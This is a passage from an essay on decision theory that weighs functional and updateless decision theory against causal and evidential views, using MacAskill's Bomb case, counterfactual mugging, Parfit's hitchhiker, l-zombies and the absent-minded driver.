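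One commenter suggested that a person might regard death as infinitely bad, in which case Right is better by both methods. But such a person could never cross a road to collect $100, since crossing carries a far greater risk of death than one in 10²⁴. If you value your life at $10 million, Left is the better policy even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as she errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions.

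MacAskill's predictor uses a simulation, which provides the link FDT requires between your choice and her prediction. He points out that predictors often wouldn't need a simulation. If Scots tended to one-box in Newcomb's problem and the English to two-box, someone could predict your choice fairly well from your nationality alone. FDT would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with your choice and recommend taking both boxes. The other situations could be just as numerous and as well correlated with your choice, but under FDT they would give you no reason to accept a loss.

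People also disagree about when two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines two calculators that are alike except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. They compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same thing in different notations if the second calculator comes from a country where people use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill concludes that nothing about the machines themselves determines whether they compute the same thing.

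Heighn (2021), in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the calculators run different algorithms but both depend on the same underlying function, however people read the display. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, thinks they run the same algorithm with different labels, and cites an approach of the philosopher David Chalmers. FDT's sympathisers disagree about this simple case, which does not help the theory, but the doubt matters less in Bomb, where the predictor simulates you in particular.

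### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill uses Bomb to support a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you are certain which state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility, because you have no uncertainty left to average over. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT does not.

He anticipates the objection that a rational person is never completely certain of a fact about the world. He replies that on some views of evidence, whatever belongs to your evidence gets probability one, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty anyway. This seems right, since someone looking at a live bomb can be sure enough that it is there.

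Guaranteed Payoffs is just situation-level evaluation restricted to cases where the agent knows everything relevant. Policy-choosers violate it whenever they leave $1,000 beside a visible million or pay the driver after reaching town. Anyone who thinks Parfit's hitchhiker should pay out of pure self-interest has already rejected the principle, so citing it won't persuade them. Bomb might, because violating the principle there is much harder to accept. MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is far less plausible than the worst advice of either CDT or EDT.

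Critics in the discussion of Heighn's post objected to the comparison with the hitchhiker, because he got his life in return for the fare. A Left-taker who sees the bomb has received nothing, since the predictor put it there by mistake and only counterparts who found an empty box benefited from the disposition to take Left. In Demski's terms, paying a reliable driver is an all-upside case and taking the bomb is a mixed-upside one, so a person can consistently pay the driver and take Right.

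### Air crashes and lottery tickets

Heighn accepts that FDT recommends Left and thinks this is correct. He argues that if your decision theory makes you take Left, you will "virtually never end up" facing the bomb, and in all but one of 10²⁴ cases you keep both your life and your $100. He quotes the commenter Vaniver, who compares critics of FDT to people who call the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding. Vaniver says the critics look only at the one case where the predictor failed, instead of judging the choice by what people knew when they made it.

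A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay made a similar comparison with a lottery. A ticket costs $100 and has one chance in 10²⁴ of winning $1 million, so nobody should buy it. But suppose that, without your knowing it, this ticket would win. If we judge by that case alone, buying it looks like the right choice, and adding a similar detail could make any sensible policy look wrong.

Both comparisons correctly show that a choice made under uncertainty can be good even if it turns out badly. The passengers boarded before anyone knew the plane would crash, and the lottery player doesn't know the ticket will win. But in Bomb, you know what is in the box before you choose. A passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash should go home, and someone who knows the ticket will win should buy it.

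One critic of Heighn described a version in which the comparisons would work. You choose between two boxes before anyone opens them. The critic said taking Left would then be a perfectly reasonable gamble with a minute chance of a terrible result. Opening the boxes before you choose changes what a situation-level theory recommends, but not what FDT recommends.

The air-crash comparison can be repaired. Suppose the airline sabotages a plane only if it predicts, almost infallibly, that you would abandon your $100 ticket on hearing that the plane was going to crash. You are at the gate and have just heard that it will crash. Someone disposed to board anyway would nearly always have had a safe flight. But the case is now just like Bomb, and ordinary judgements about air crashes no longer support boarding.

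Besides, the critics can take the other cases into account. Policy-level evaluation gives the fatal case its proper weight of 10⁻²⁴. The critics want to know why someone who can see the bomb should still decide by a sum that uses that weight, and repeating that the weight is small doesn't answer them.

How often you face this situation also depends on what you do. People who would take Left on seeing a bomb hardly ever see one, while people who would take Right see one almost every time. Suppose you initially thought you were equally likely to be either kind of person. On seeing the bomb, you should conclude that the odds are 10²⁴ to one that you are the kind who takes Right. Someone still deciding therefore can't assume that this situation is rare for people like them, because it is rare only for people who take Left, and they haven't yet decided whether to do that.

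A defender can answer that you should not revise these probabilities after seeing the bomb. That is consistent, but the argument from rarity then works only if the critic already accepts updateless reasoning.

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are assessing different things. CDT and EDT set a standard for whether an act is rational, while defenders of FDT seem to look for the best procedure for choosing acts and then approve of whatever acts it produces. The standard and the best procedure may differ, as they do in chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, so good players follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

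Heighn largely agrees with this description. He says the point of FDT is to produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime, even if it sometimes recommends a strange act. But an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left will soon be dead and will meet no more predictors, so FDT does very badly over that agent's actual lifetime. The claim is true only of expected lifetime utility, calculated before the predictor makes her forecast. Heighn still needs a reason to judge the act from that earlier point.

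### What the story leaves out

Several people have complained that MacAskill's description doesn't settle what FDT would recommend. He says that the predictor simulated you, but not what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb and no note, the predictor learned what you would do on different evidence, which one commenter compared to pressing different buttons on two identical calculators. In that case, FDT would have no reason to recommend Left once you see the bomb.

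An exact simulation has to include the note, so the predictor must write it before she knows what the simulated person will do. You can still see the bomb, but as a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay pointed out, the note is then no evidence of what she predicted.

The description also covers too few policies. A commenter on Heighn's *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* considered an agent that takes Left unless there is a bomb in it, and otherwise takes Right. If the predictor forecasts Left, she leaves that box empty and the agent takes it. If she forecasts Right, she puts a bomb in Left and the agent takes Right. Either forecast comes true, so she can choose whether the agent loses $100, and the agent never dies. If she is kind, this is the best policy, and it includes taking Right on seeing a bomb.

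For someone who values their life at $10 million, always taking Left costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average. Taking whichever box is safe costs $100 times the chance that the predictor chooses to put a bomb in Left, so it is better only if that chance is below one in 10¹⁹. Always taking Left is therefore still the better policy unless the agent is almost certain in advance that the predictor won't put a bomb there.

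*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which proposes a separate commitment theory, removes most of these problems. In its version, the predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left, and is wrong once in 10²⁴ times *in this situation*. This gives the table above.

The words "in this situation" matter because a low overall error rate isn't enough. A supposed predictor could forecast Right for everybody and put a bomb in every Left box. If only one person in 10²⁴ takes Left, the predictor's error rate is as low as the one MacAskill describes, but everyone who takes Left dies.

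You could also reasonably doubt that the predictor is as good as the story claims. Suppose you value your life at $10 million and think beforehand that there is a chance d that she is a fraud who plants bombs at random half the time. A policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb then costs you an average of $5 million × d because she may be a fraud, and saves you about $100 if she is genuine. Taking Right is the better policy if d is more than about one in 50,000. Hardly anyone would start out that confident that a stranger could predict them almost perfectly. So for most real people, taking Right is also better under policy-level evaluation.

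One commenter on Heighn's post reached the same practical conclusion. He said he would take Right because no evidence would convince him that a predictor was so accurate. MacAskill can reply that he stipulated the accuracy as part of the case. He is entitled to do that, but people may be unable to imagine having no doubts about it, which makes their horror at taking Left weaker evidence against FDT.

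A defender of UDT in the same discussion objected that the story presents the bomb as a fact. He argued that when someone chooses a policy, the policy may prevent a described situation from arising, and that this one is "almost completely not real" for a Left-taker. We can ask what a computer program would return for an input it never receives, and a predictor can use the answer. If the predictor were infallible, no Left-taker would ever see a bomb, and this reply would answer the objection to UDT. But MacAskill made his predictor fallible, so a few Left-takers do see a bomb, as the defender concedes by saying "almost", and they still have to decide what to do.

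### The sleeper's leg

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection without using Guaranteed Payoffs as a formal principle. He says the rarity of the case doesn't matter, because the bomb is in the box and you know exactly what will happen if you take Left. Defenders of FDT have told him that it is unfair to describe this as burning to death for no benefit, because the benefit comes from having the disposition. He answers that by the time you choose, you know everything the act will bring about, and none of it is good for you.

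In a case he adds himself, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. If he predicts that you would, he wakes you. Otherwise, you stay asleep. You woke thirty years ago. Should you cut off your leg?

Let W be the value of waking up and C be how bad it is to lose the leg in this way. A policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − C), because you have to cut only if you wake. A policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy if W is more than about 1.001 times C. Under situation-level evaluation, keeping the leg is better, because you are already awake.

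Nobody can defend cutting by saying that they live mostly in other situations. The predictor wakes 99.9% of the people who would cut, and everyone it wakes reaches the day when the leg has to be cut off. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Case | Best policy | How often its followers face the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Take Left on seeing a bomb | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay after tails | 1 in 2 |
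| Hitchhiker, with a 99% reliable driver | Pay in town | 99 in 100 |
| Sleeper | Cut off the leg | 999 in 1,000 |

Policy-level evaluation favors accepting the loss in all four cases, although the loss is very rare in one and almost certain in another. Rarity keeps the expected loss from the Left policy small in Bomb, but it can't be the general reason for accepting a known loss.

The sleeper case is in one way a better objection to FDT than Bomb, because its predictor is wrong once in a thousand times, which people can easily imagine, and small doubts about him don't change which policy is best. But nearly everyone who cuts off a leg has had thirty years awake because they were the kind of person who would do it. This weakens the objection by making the case closely resemble Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the money. Someone who would pay the driver has to explain why the leg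 is different. The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, because the policy is worth following only if waking is worth more than the leg. The thirty-year delay may make the obligation feel old, but neither theory gives any weight to that.

One commenter on the essay said that Bentham's Bulldog wants never to do anything silly in the situation he is in, while Yudkowsky wants the most utility overall if he can set his algorithm. That describes the disagreement well but doesn't give either of them a reason to change his mind.

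A better reply uses an unenforceable bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1. The other side will honour the bet only if it predicts that you would pay after losing. The bet is worth 50 cents to you on average, but under Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out if you lose, so an agent who follows the principle never gets the $2. The principle can therefore cost you money in fairly ordinary dealings, without fires or astronomical numbers. The reply also doesn't depend on losses being rare, because half the people who take the bet lose.

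Another commenter redescribed Bomb as extortion. Someone says that there is a bomb in your house and demands $100 to stop it going off. He builds a real bomb if he predicts that you would pay and otherwise bluffs, so people who would refuse are in danger only when he predicts wrongly. In this version, taking Left means refusing to pay, which looks like standing up to a bully, much as the trading program does when it refuses its blackmailer. But part of the appeal of standing up to bullies is that it discourages the next one, and MacAskill ruled that out by making you the last person in the universe. Without that reason, refusing to pay and dying looks much less admirable.

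### What a small share can justify

For someone who already accepts policy-level evaluation, how large a loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the present situation was. It is worth risking almost anything for $100 if the chance of loss is one in 10²⁴, but not if it is one in two. Someone who rejects policy-level evaluation considers this calculation irrelevant. They agree that the bomb was unlikely, but think that this stopped mattering when they saw it.

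The appeal to rarity does refute one of MacAskill's claims. He says that if we judge decision theories by the utility they achieve, FDT does very poorly however we make that idea precise. But we could calculate the expected utility of each policy before the predictor makes her forecast. By that measure, taking Left in Bomb does better than taking Right by almost $100, though this doesn't show that the measure is the correct one.

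We might also have reason to distrust our reaction to Bomb, since nobody has reliable intuitions about one chance in 10²⁴. We can check this by making the predictor less accurate. If she erred once in 200,000 times, taking Left would cost someone who values their life at $10 million an average of $50, and taking Right would cost almost $100. The Left policy still costs less on average, and the probability is now about as familiar as those in road-safety statistics. I doubt that anyone who recoils from taking the bomb in MacAskill's version would take it in this one, so their objection is to choosing a death they can see coming.

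The argument would give a separate reason to accept the loss only if the agent literally lived in the other situations. Then even a self-interested agent that cares nothing for policies might accept a loss here because its choice brought it gains there, as people put up with a bad day for the sake of another part of their lives. But the agent in front of the bomb has been told only that those other situations were probable, not that it is living in them.

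## Must unrealised situations be real, or be cared about, for them to count?

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), an online post by the same author as *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, considers an AI that is blackmailed as soon as it is switched on, before it can commit itself to refusing. The blackmailer, Omega, demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. Omega predicts almost perfectly and threatens only those it expects to pay. The post argues that refusing makes sense here only if we accept some unusual claim about reality, such as that other branches exist in which the refusal protects the AI.

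Such a claim has to persuade people who update on what they see and care only about the actual world. They pay the blackmailer, and they refuse to hand over $100 after tails in counterfactual mugging. They can accept every figure in the policy sum and still object that the other situations did not occur and that they have no stake in what would have happened in them.

### All possible worlds

In his first post on UDT, Wei Dai suggested the Level IV multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory. This is the cosmologist Max Tegmark's term for a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Some of these structures contain the agent after heads and others contain it after tails. Seeing tails tells the agent which kind it is in, but the other kind still exists. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai said that not updating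 fits this picture very well, because if all possible worlds exist, there is no obvious reason to give zero weight to the ones you don't see.

*Modal realism* is the related view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Its best-known defender, David Lewis, was also a causal decision theorist. So a person can believe that other worlds are real and still hold that a choice should depend on what it causes in this one.

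The existence of those worlds also does not give anyone a reason to care about them. One early reader of Dai's theory said that he did not care what happened in mathematical structures other than the world he was in, so he might as well have updated on what he observed. Another reader answered that anyone who expected to meet cases like counterfactual mugging would want their future self to care, but this repeats the argument from commitment and has the same limits.

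Modal realism does change what the updater's claim means, though. If every world contains people who regard their own as the actual one, "I care only about the actual world" means "I care only about this world", which is a preference rather than a claim about what exists. That preference is also hard to state exactly, because an agent's observations so far fit many worlds that differ in places the agent has not observed.

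The view is harder to defend when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. The other "world" is then impossible, and Dai concedes that it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too.

### Both sides of a quantum coin

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics requires a weaker assumption, since all its branches belong to one physical universe. If Omega tossed a quantum coin and it landed tails, there is another, equally real branch where it landed heads, and where someone with the agent's entire past up to the toss either gets $10,000 or doesn't. Drescher pointed out that the prior probabilities then describe a physical quantity, the weights of the branches.

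In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, addressed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares says that before you look at a quantum coin, there is no fact about whether you are the person who will see heads or the person who will see tails, because both develop from you. If you then see tails, this makes it more natural to care about your counterpart who saw heads than about a stranger in some other mathematical structure.

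An agent can pay in this case even if it updates on being in the tails branch, by comparing its own loss of $100 with its counterpart's gain of $10,000. It has to care about the counterpart and, like an EDT or FDT agent, connect its payment with Omega's forecast. A CDT agent will conclude that paying does nothing for anybody in the other branch.

With an ordinary coin, the same agent may refuse. It cares equally about its counterparts in all real branches, so it pays if the share of branches in which the coin lands heads, h, is above about 1%, which is where 10,000h exceeds 100(1 − h). Nesov stipulated that his coin landed tails in nearly all branches, so this agent refuses in his version. An agent following UDT still pays, because heads and tails were equally likely as far as it knew before the toss. The prior in UDT therefore represents the agent's uncertainty, which need not match the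 share of real branches with each result.

The two agents will often act alike. If you can't tell which kind of coin Omega used, but you think there is more than a 1% chance that an equally weighted heads branch exists, caring about that branch is enough to make you pay. If you then learned that the coin was ordinary, you would no longer have that reason to pay, but a defender of UDT thinks you should still pay.

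### Minds that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the blackmail paper, has an argument that works even if only one world exists. It relies on *l-zombies* ("logical zombies"), Fallenstein's term for people who could have existed but don't. For each l-zombie, there is a computer program that nobody ever runs. If somebody ran it, it would go through all of that person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am".

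Fallenstein's *SUDT* applies this to a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It has landed heads, and Omega will create a benevolent superintelligence if you choose H or wipe out humanity if you choose T. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have wiped out humanity if it predicted you would choose H, and created the superintelligence if it predicted T. A policy of choosing H leads to the good outcome once in 1,000 tosses, and a policy of choosing T does so 999 times, but anyone who updates on heads chooses H.

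Fallenstein chooses T. If the coin had landed tails, nobody would have heard Omega say it landed heads. But the version of you that hears this would still exist as a mathematical object, and what it would choose would decide humanity's fate. You can't argue "I am conscious, so the coin must have landed heads", because that version would make the same argument.

This covers cases that commitment doesn't. Suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple after tails. You have always known that it isn't purple, so you would never have gained by binding yourself to choose T. Fallenstein once thought this was a good reason to choose H, but gave up that view partly because of l-zombies.

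Fallenstein still thinks you may believe that you exist. If everyone reasons "I think, therefore I am", everyone who consciously thinks it is right, and the l-zombies' mistake does no harm unless something in the real world depends on what they would do. So on this account, what you ought to believe doesn't settle what you ought to do. You should choose T while believing that the coin landed heads and that humanity is about to die, and you should be deeply sad about it.

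Critics replied that a program nobody runs doesn't think or choose anything, just as a calculator that nobody switches on never adds 6 and 9. A defender answered that pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and a decision procedure has an output in the same sense. That seems right, but it gives the argument less than it needs. The updater already agreed that there was a fact about what they would choose when they agreed that Omega could forecast it. They can add that they are more than that fact, because they are actually having the conversation. (If Omega has to run the program to make its forecast, the agent has a more ordinary worry, that it is inside the forecast.)

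Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same separation between a person and a procedure. Its agent Fiona, who can see the million in the transparent boxes, reasons that if her procedure outputs "take both", her brain is probably not running that procedure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has gone further, saying that he isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist or is himself in one.

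*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that this kind of doubt gives FDT's answers only if the agent is completely agnostic about whether its experiences are happening, since even a little confidence that they are would push it towards paying blackmailers whom FDT refuses. The post calls such agnosticism obviously wrong. Few updaters are likely to be persuaded by an argument about Omega to give up their certainty that they are having experiences.

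### What an observation proves

Soares defends a related claim without appealing to minds that nobody runs. He thinks an agent can observe a situation that its own choice makes impossible. His example in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* is Parfit's hitchhiker, who stands at a cash machine in town, deciding whether to pay the driver who rescued him. MacAskill's principle implies that paying gives up a guaranteed gain. Soares answers that if the driver correctly predicted the hitchhiker's choice, "in town and not paying" was never an option, so a hitchhiker who imagines not paying should imagine dying in the desert.

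He compares this with an odd offer: you may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. The cookie looks better, but taking it would make the description false, so you can't tell from the description what you would then get. You also need to know what happens to people who make it false, and in the hitchhiker's case you do, because the driver leaves them in the desert. The title of *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) summarises the idea.

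Soares divides the problem into two cases when the driver is fallible. If she misread you, everyone agrees that you should keep the money. If she read you correctly, keeping it is a contradiction. He says the leading theories agree about how to combine such cases, so they can disagree only about the case in which the driver is right.

Carlsmith saw that a hitchhiker who wants to keep the money can argue, once in town, that if they don't pay, the driver must have misread them, in which case not paying is correct. Soares thinks this wrongly treats the driver's accuracy as something the hitchhiker controls. But an updater needs only a conditional probability, and the driver misread everyone who reaches town and keeps their money. Splitting the problem into cases helps Soares only if the agent weighs the cases without using both what it sees and what it is considering doing, and the two sides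 disagree about whether it should weigh them that way.

If the driver is infallible, the updater's position is harder to defend, because the updater has to admit that nobody has ever reached town and kept the money. Soares's argument then concerns the actual world and doesn't require anyone to care about a counterpart. It still faces a difficulty, because the hitchhiker remembers the ride into town and must imagine never having taken it. Carlsmith suggested that this was false as metaphysics. Soares accepted that objection as legitimate, unlike the complaint about guaranteed payoffs.

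The newly created AI can use the same reasoning if its blackmailer is infallible, because refusing would contradict the story in which it receives the threat. But this reasoning gives no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks for money whether or not the agent would pay, so refusing doesn't contradict the story, however good Omega is at predicting.

### More real and less real

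One commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* thought it a mistake to ask whether a situation exists at all. On this view, existence comes in degrees, and a choice makes some situations exist more and others less. The commenter argued that refusing blackmail doesn't change what happens in other branches, because they differ from yours in that you already aren't blackmailed there. Instead, according to the commenter, refusing gives those branches more weight and branches like yours less.

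Suppose the trading program faces a blackmailer who errs 1% of the time. The situation in which the blackmailer makes the demand has a weight of 0.99 if the program would pay and 0.01 if it would refuse. Refusing therefore makes that situation $50 million worse but greatly reduces its weight. In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each keep a weight of one half, but paying moves all the weight of heads to the situation in which Omega hands over $10,000.

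These weights are the probabilities in the policy sum, taken as a measure of how real each situation is. *SUDT* calls this quantity "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name for something nobody understands. If it exists, an agent in an improbable situation lives mostly in other situations. But the agent could not observe how much its own situation exists, and a person who takes the bomb burns just as painfully at a weight of 10⁻²⁴. To convince an updater that such a death matters less, one would have to show that they should care about situations in proportion to their weight, which the policy-level rule already assumes.

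### Caring without believing

A defender of paying can drop the claim that other situations exist and say only that the agent cares about them. Dai allowed for this in his first post, where he wrote that if we have direct preferences about mathematical structures, those structures don't need to exist physically.

How much an agent has to care depends on the stakes, as another of Dai's examples shows. He changes counterfactual mugging so that Omega would have given a prize of only $101 after heads, and still asks for $100 after tails. Let w be the value the agent puts on a dollar for its counterpart after heads, compared with a dollar for itself after tails. Paying is worth 0.5 × (w × prize − $100).

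| Prize after heads | Full concern (w = 1) | Slight discount (w = 0.99) | No concern (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | $4,900 | −$50 |
| $101 | $0.50 | −$0.005 | −$50 |

An agent that cares about its counterpart 1% as much as about itself just breaks even when the prize is $10,000. If the prize is $101, an agent that cares 1% less about its counterpart than about itself will refuse. An agent that starts discounting its counterpart's interests only when it sees tails would also want to get out of a contract it had happily signed before the toss.

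Dai took the possibility of a discount seriously because he doubts that UDT can represent selfishness. Two copies of a UDT agent both care about copy 1 and copy 2 in the same proportions, whereas each copy of a selfish human cares more about itself. In a comment on *SUDT*, Dai said that until we know whether such selfishness is a mistake, he isn't sure that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly.

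Another commenter there constructed a utility function for someone who doesn't care at all about worlds they don't inhabit. It distinguishes outcomes in the decider's own world from outcomes in other worlds, and gives good and bad outcomes in other worlds equal value. With that function, the best choice after heads is H, just as if the decider had updated.

Fallenstein agreed that such a person should choose H, since a decision theory shouldn't dictate what people value, but denied that this is just another way of describing ordinary updating. To imitate updating, we would have to give the same fixed value, k, to every outcome in which the agent making the decision never consciously exists. This works as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect whether it gets to make the decision. If it does, the best choice can depend on k.

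In the hitchhiker case, suppose again that rescue is worth $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000 and the driver is infallible. Paying is worth $999,000. If the hitchhiker would refuse, nobody stands in town making this decision, so refusing is worth k, and the hitchhiker should pay if k is below $999,000. An agent that simply updates compares $999,000 with $1,000,000 and refuses, without using k. Fallenstein also said that if they imagined being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, they would still care what happened there.

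*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* dismisses the appeal to concern alone as a formal trick, because nobody cares about what they don't feel to be real. This may underestimate what people can care about. But someone who is indifferent to a prize that nobody will receive hasn't overlooked anything, so the appeal explains why an agent who cares about unrealised situations would pay without giving other agents an argument for paying.

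### Folding at poker

Several people who replied to the post thought that FDT needed no claim about other worlds. One gave an example from poker, where the best strategy may require a player to fold some of the time. The player rolls a die to decide, and it comes up "fold". The commenter said that raising might then have a higher expected value, but folding is still correct because an opponent would adjust to anyone who always raised. Game theorists give this advice without believing in a world where the die landed differently.

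The post's author answered that poker players usually play many hands, so they have ordinary reasons to stick to a strategy. The commenter then imagined a single game against an alien who flies away afterwards. The author said that anyone who still gave the same advice would be wrong.

Both seem to have missed a simpler problem with the example. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, your opponent bets another $100, and your hand beats only a bluff. In equilibrium, one in three of these bets is a bluff and you call half the time. Calling wins you $200 a third of the time and loses $100 otherwise. That averages zero, the same as folding, so obeying the die doesn't lower your expected winnings. If calling had a higher expected value, the equilibrium strategy would never fold in that position.

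So the two rules agree in poker, where an updater can also fold. The card game with Alice and Bob is a better example, because hiding a Low card does cost Alice 25 cents. But in that game the advice to hide it is controversial, and an updater will tell her to show it.

### The dispute over metaphysics

According to the post, people arguing about FDT avoid the real disagreement, and commenters on Bentham's Bulldog's *Functional Decision Theory* mostly argued about what "rational" should mean. The post also blames Yudkowsky and Soares for presenting the theory as if it needed no metaphysics. Garrabrant has said that the central question in FDT is whether you should identify with your algorithm, whereas most decision theorists think of an agent as a physical object. Dai, who had reviewed a draft of the FDT paper, agreed that it played down this question.

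Critics of the post said that an agent can use a model to decide without claiming that everything in the model exists. People assign probabilities to possible worlds without believing that those worlds exist. In a deterministic universe, even a CDT agent considers acts that it was never going to perform. One commenter imagined an AI defending its refusal to pay. The AI would say that it uses the word "real" for things it expects to see and can interact with, and that modelling a different present is shorthand for modelling the reasoning of Omega, which certainly exists.

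The author replied that probabilities might be very slightly metaphysical, but that thinking your own reality may be impossible is something like 100 times more so. A CDT agent imagines acts it could make real by choosing them, whereas an FDT agent imagines that its choice could rule out the situation it is in.

The critics are right that an agent can follow FDT without any opinion about other worlds, but that doesn't give the newly created AI a reason to follow it. When one critic said that an act is good if it belongs to the best strategy, the author asked in what sense the strategy was best for an AI already facing the threat. The critic answered that it has the best outcomes in the AI's model when the AI imagines changing its strategy, which is policy-level evaluation again. The author is right that this won't persuade an updater. But claiming that other worlds are real won't necessarily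 persuade one either, because people can believe in other worlds without caring what happens there.

To persuade someone who cares only about the actual world, an argument has to give them information about that world. The quantum coin argument does this if they count every branch as part of the actual world, care about the people in every branch, and accept that their choice is linked to Omega's forecast. Soares's argument does this when the predictor can't be wrong, but only in cases where one of their options, refusing or paying, would have kept them out of the situation. Neither argument gives them a reason to pay Omega after an ordinary coin has landed tails.

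Situations that did not occur may not count for people with *indexical values*, which are values that refer to "me", "here" or "now". In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai considers whether updating may simply be correct for these people. He leaves open whether having such values is a mistake, and says he can imagine either answer.

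## Can an agent who updates reach the best policy by being unsure where it is?

An agent can update on everything it observes and still not know which of several moments it is in. It can then weigh all the possibilities without caring about situations that did not occur. In some problems, this uncertainty is enough to lead an updating agent to the best policy.

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there he must leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and by the second he will have forgotten whether he passed the first. The LessWrong entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that nobody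 is making predictions about him, so a predictor can't be the source of any trouble he gets into.

### The plan and the second thoughts

The driver can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and another at the second. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

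4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

Now he sees an exit. Over many such trips he would meet the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three in five of the exits he meets are first exits. Suppose he therefore gives a credence of 3/5 to being at the first, and reconsiders what p should be from here on. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p. The weighted average is

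0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = 1/3. By this reckoning, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who really continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1 per trip. Nor would he be content with 1/3 for long, because anyone who follows that plan should be more confident of being at the first exit, and that confidence favours a different p again. Piccione and Rubinstein found that this kind of second thought leaves only one plan alone, which is to continue with probability 4/9, and that plan averages about 1.19.

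They called this a paradox because the driver's preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit, so he shouldn't need to reconsider his plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that when people are absent-minded, probabilities may change even without new information. Their passenger makes no decisions and rides in a car that leaves the highway at each exit with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the chance that the car leaves at the first exit is 1/2. If credence is proportional to how often each exit is met, the passenger at an exit should be two-thirds confident that it is the first, so the chance that the trip ends at the first exit is now 1/3.

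### Choosing only the present act

The same three game theorists argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning a trip and acting at an exit call for different considerations but don't conflict. At an exit, the driver decides only whether to turn off there. He should hold fixed what he does at the other exit, where he either will continue with probability 2/3 or has already continued.

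- Leaving is worth 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first it leads to the second, where he will leave a third of the time, so it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. On average that is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The 1.8 came from applying the new probability to an exit still ahead of him but not to one behind him. He can be at the second exit only if he continued at the first, and a driver who continues only a third of the time would usually have left at the first.

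Equal values don't give the driver any positive reason to follow the plan, either. Leaving for certain would be just as good, as far as he can tell at the exit, provided that he doesn't do the same at the other one. A policy is *stable* in this sense if an agent that expects to follow it can't gain by doing something else just once. (Philosophers say "ratifiable".)

Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same solution, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but they were not sure it was right. It assumes that the driver can depart from his plan at this exit without departing from it at the other. One could instead assume that any rule he adopts here, he also adopts at the other exit. They found both assumptions somewhat appealing but thought neither was always valid. CDT and EDT disagree in much the same way over the Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program, except that the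 driver's twin is himself a few minutes earlier or later.

### Which credence the driver needs

The balance at 1.6 depends on the credence of 3/5. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that we should formulate such problems so that no chooser faces the same decision twice on one path. One way of doing this yields the 3/5 by ordinary updating. Two drivers share the car, and a fair coin determines which of them decides at the first exit and which decides at the second, if they reach it. Each continues with probability 2/3. The chance that a given driver is assigned the first exit is 1/2, and the chance that he is assigned the second and the car reaches it is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A driver who is asked to decide should therefore give the first exit odds of three to two, which is a credence of 3/5.

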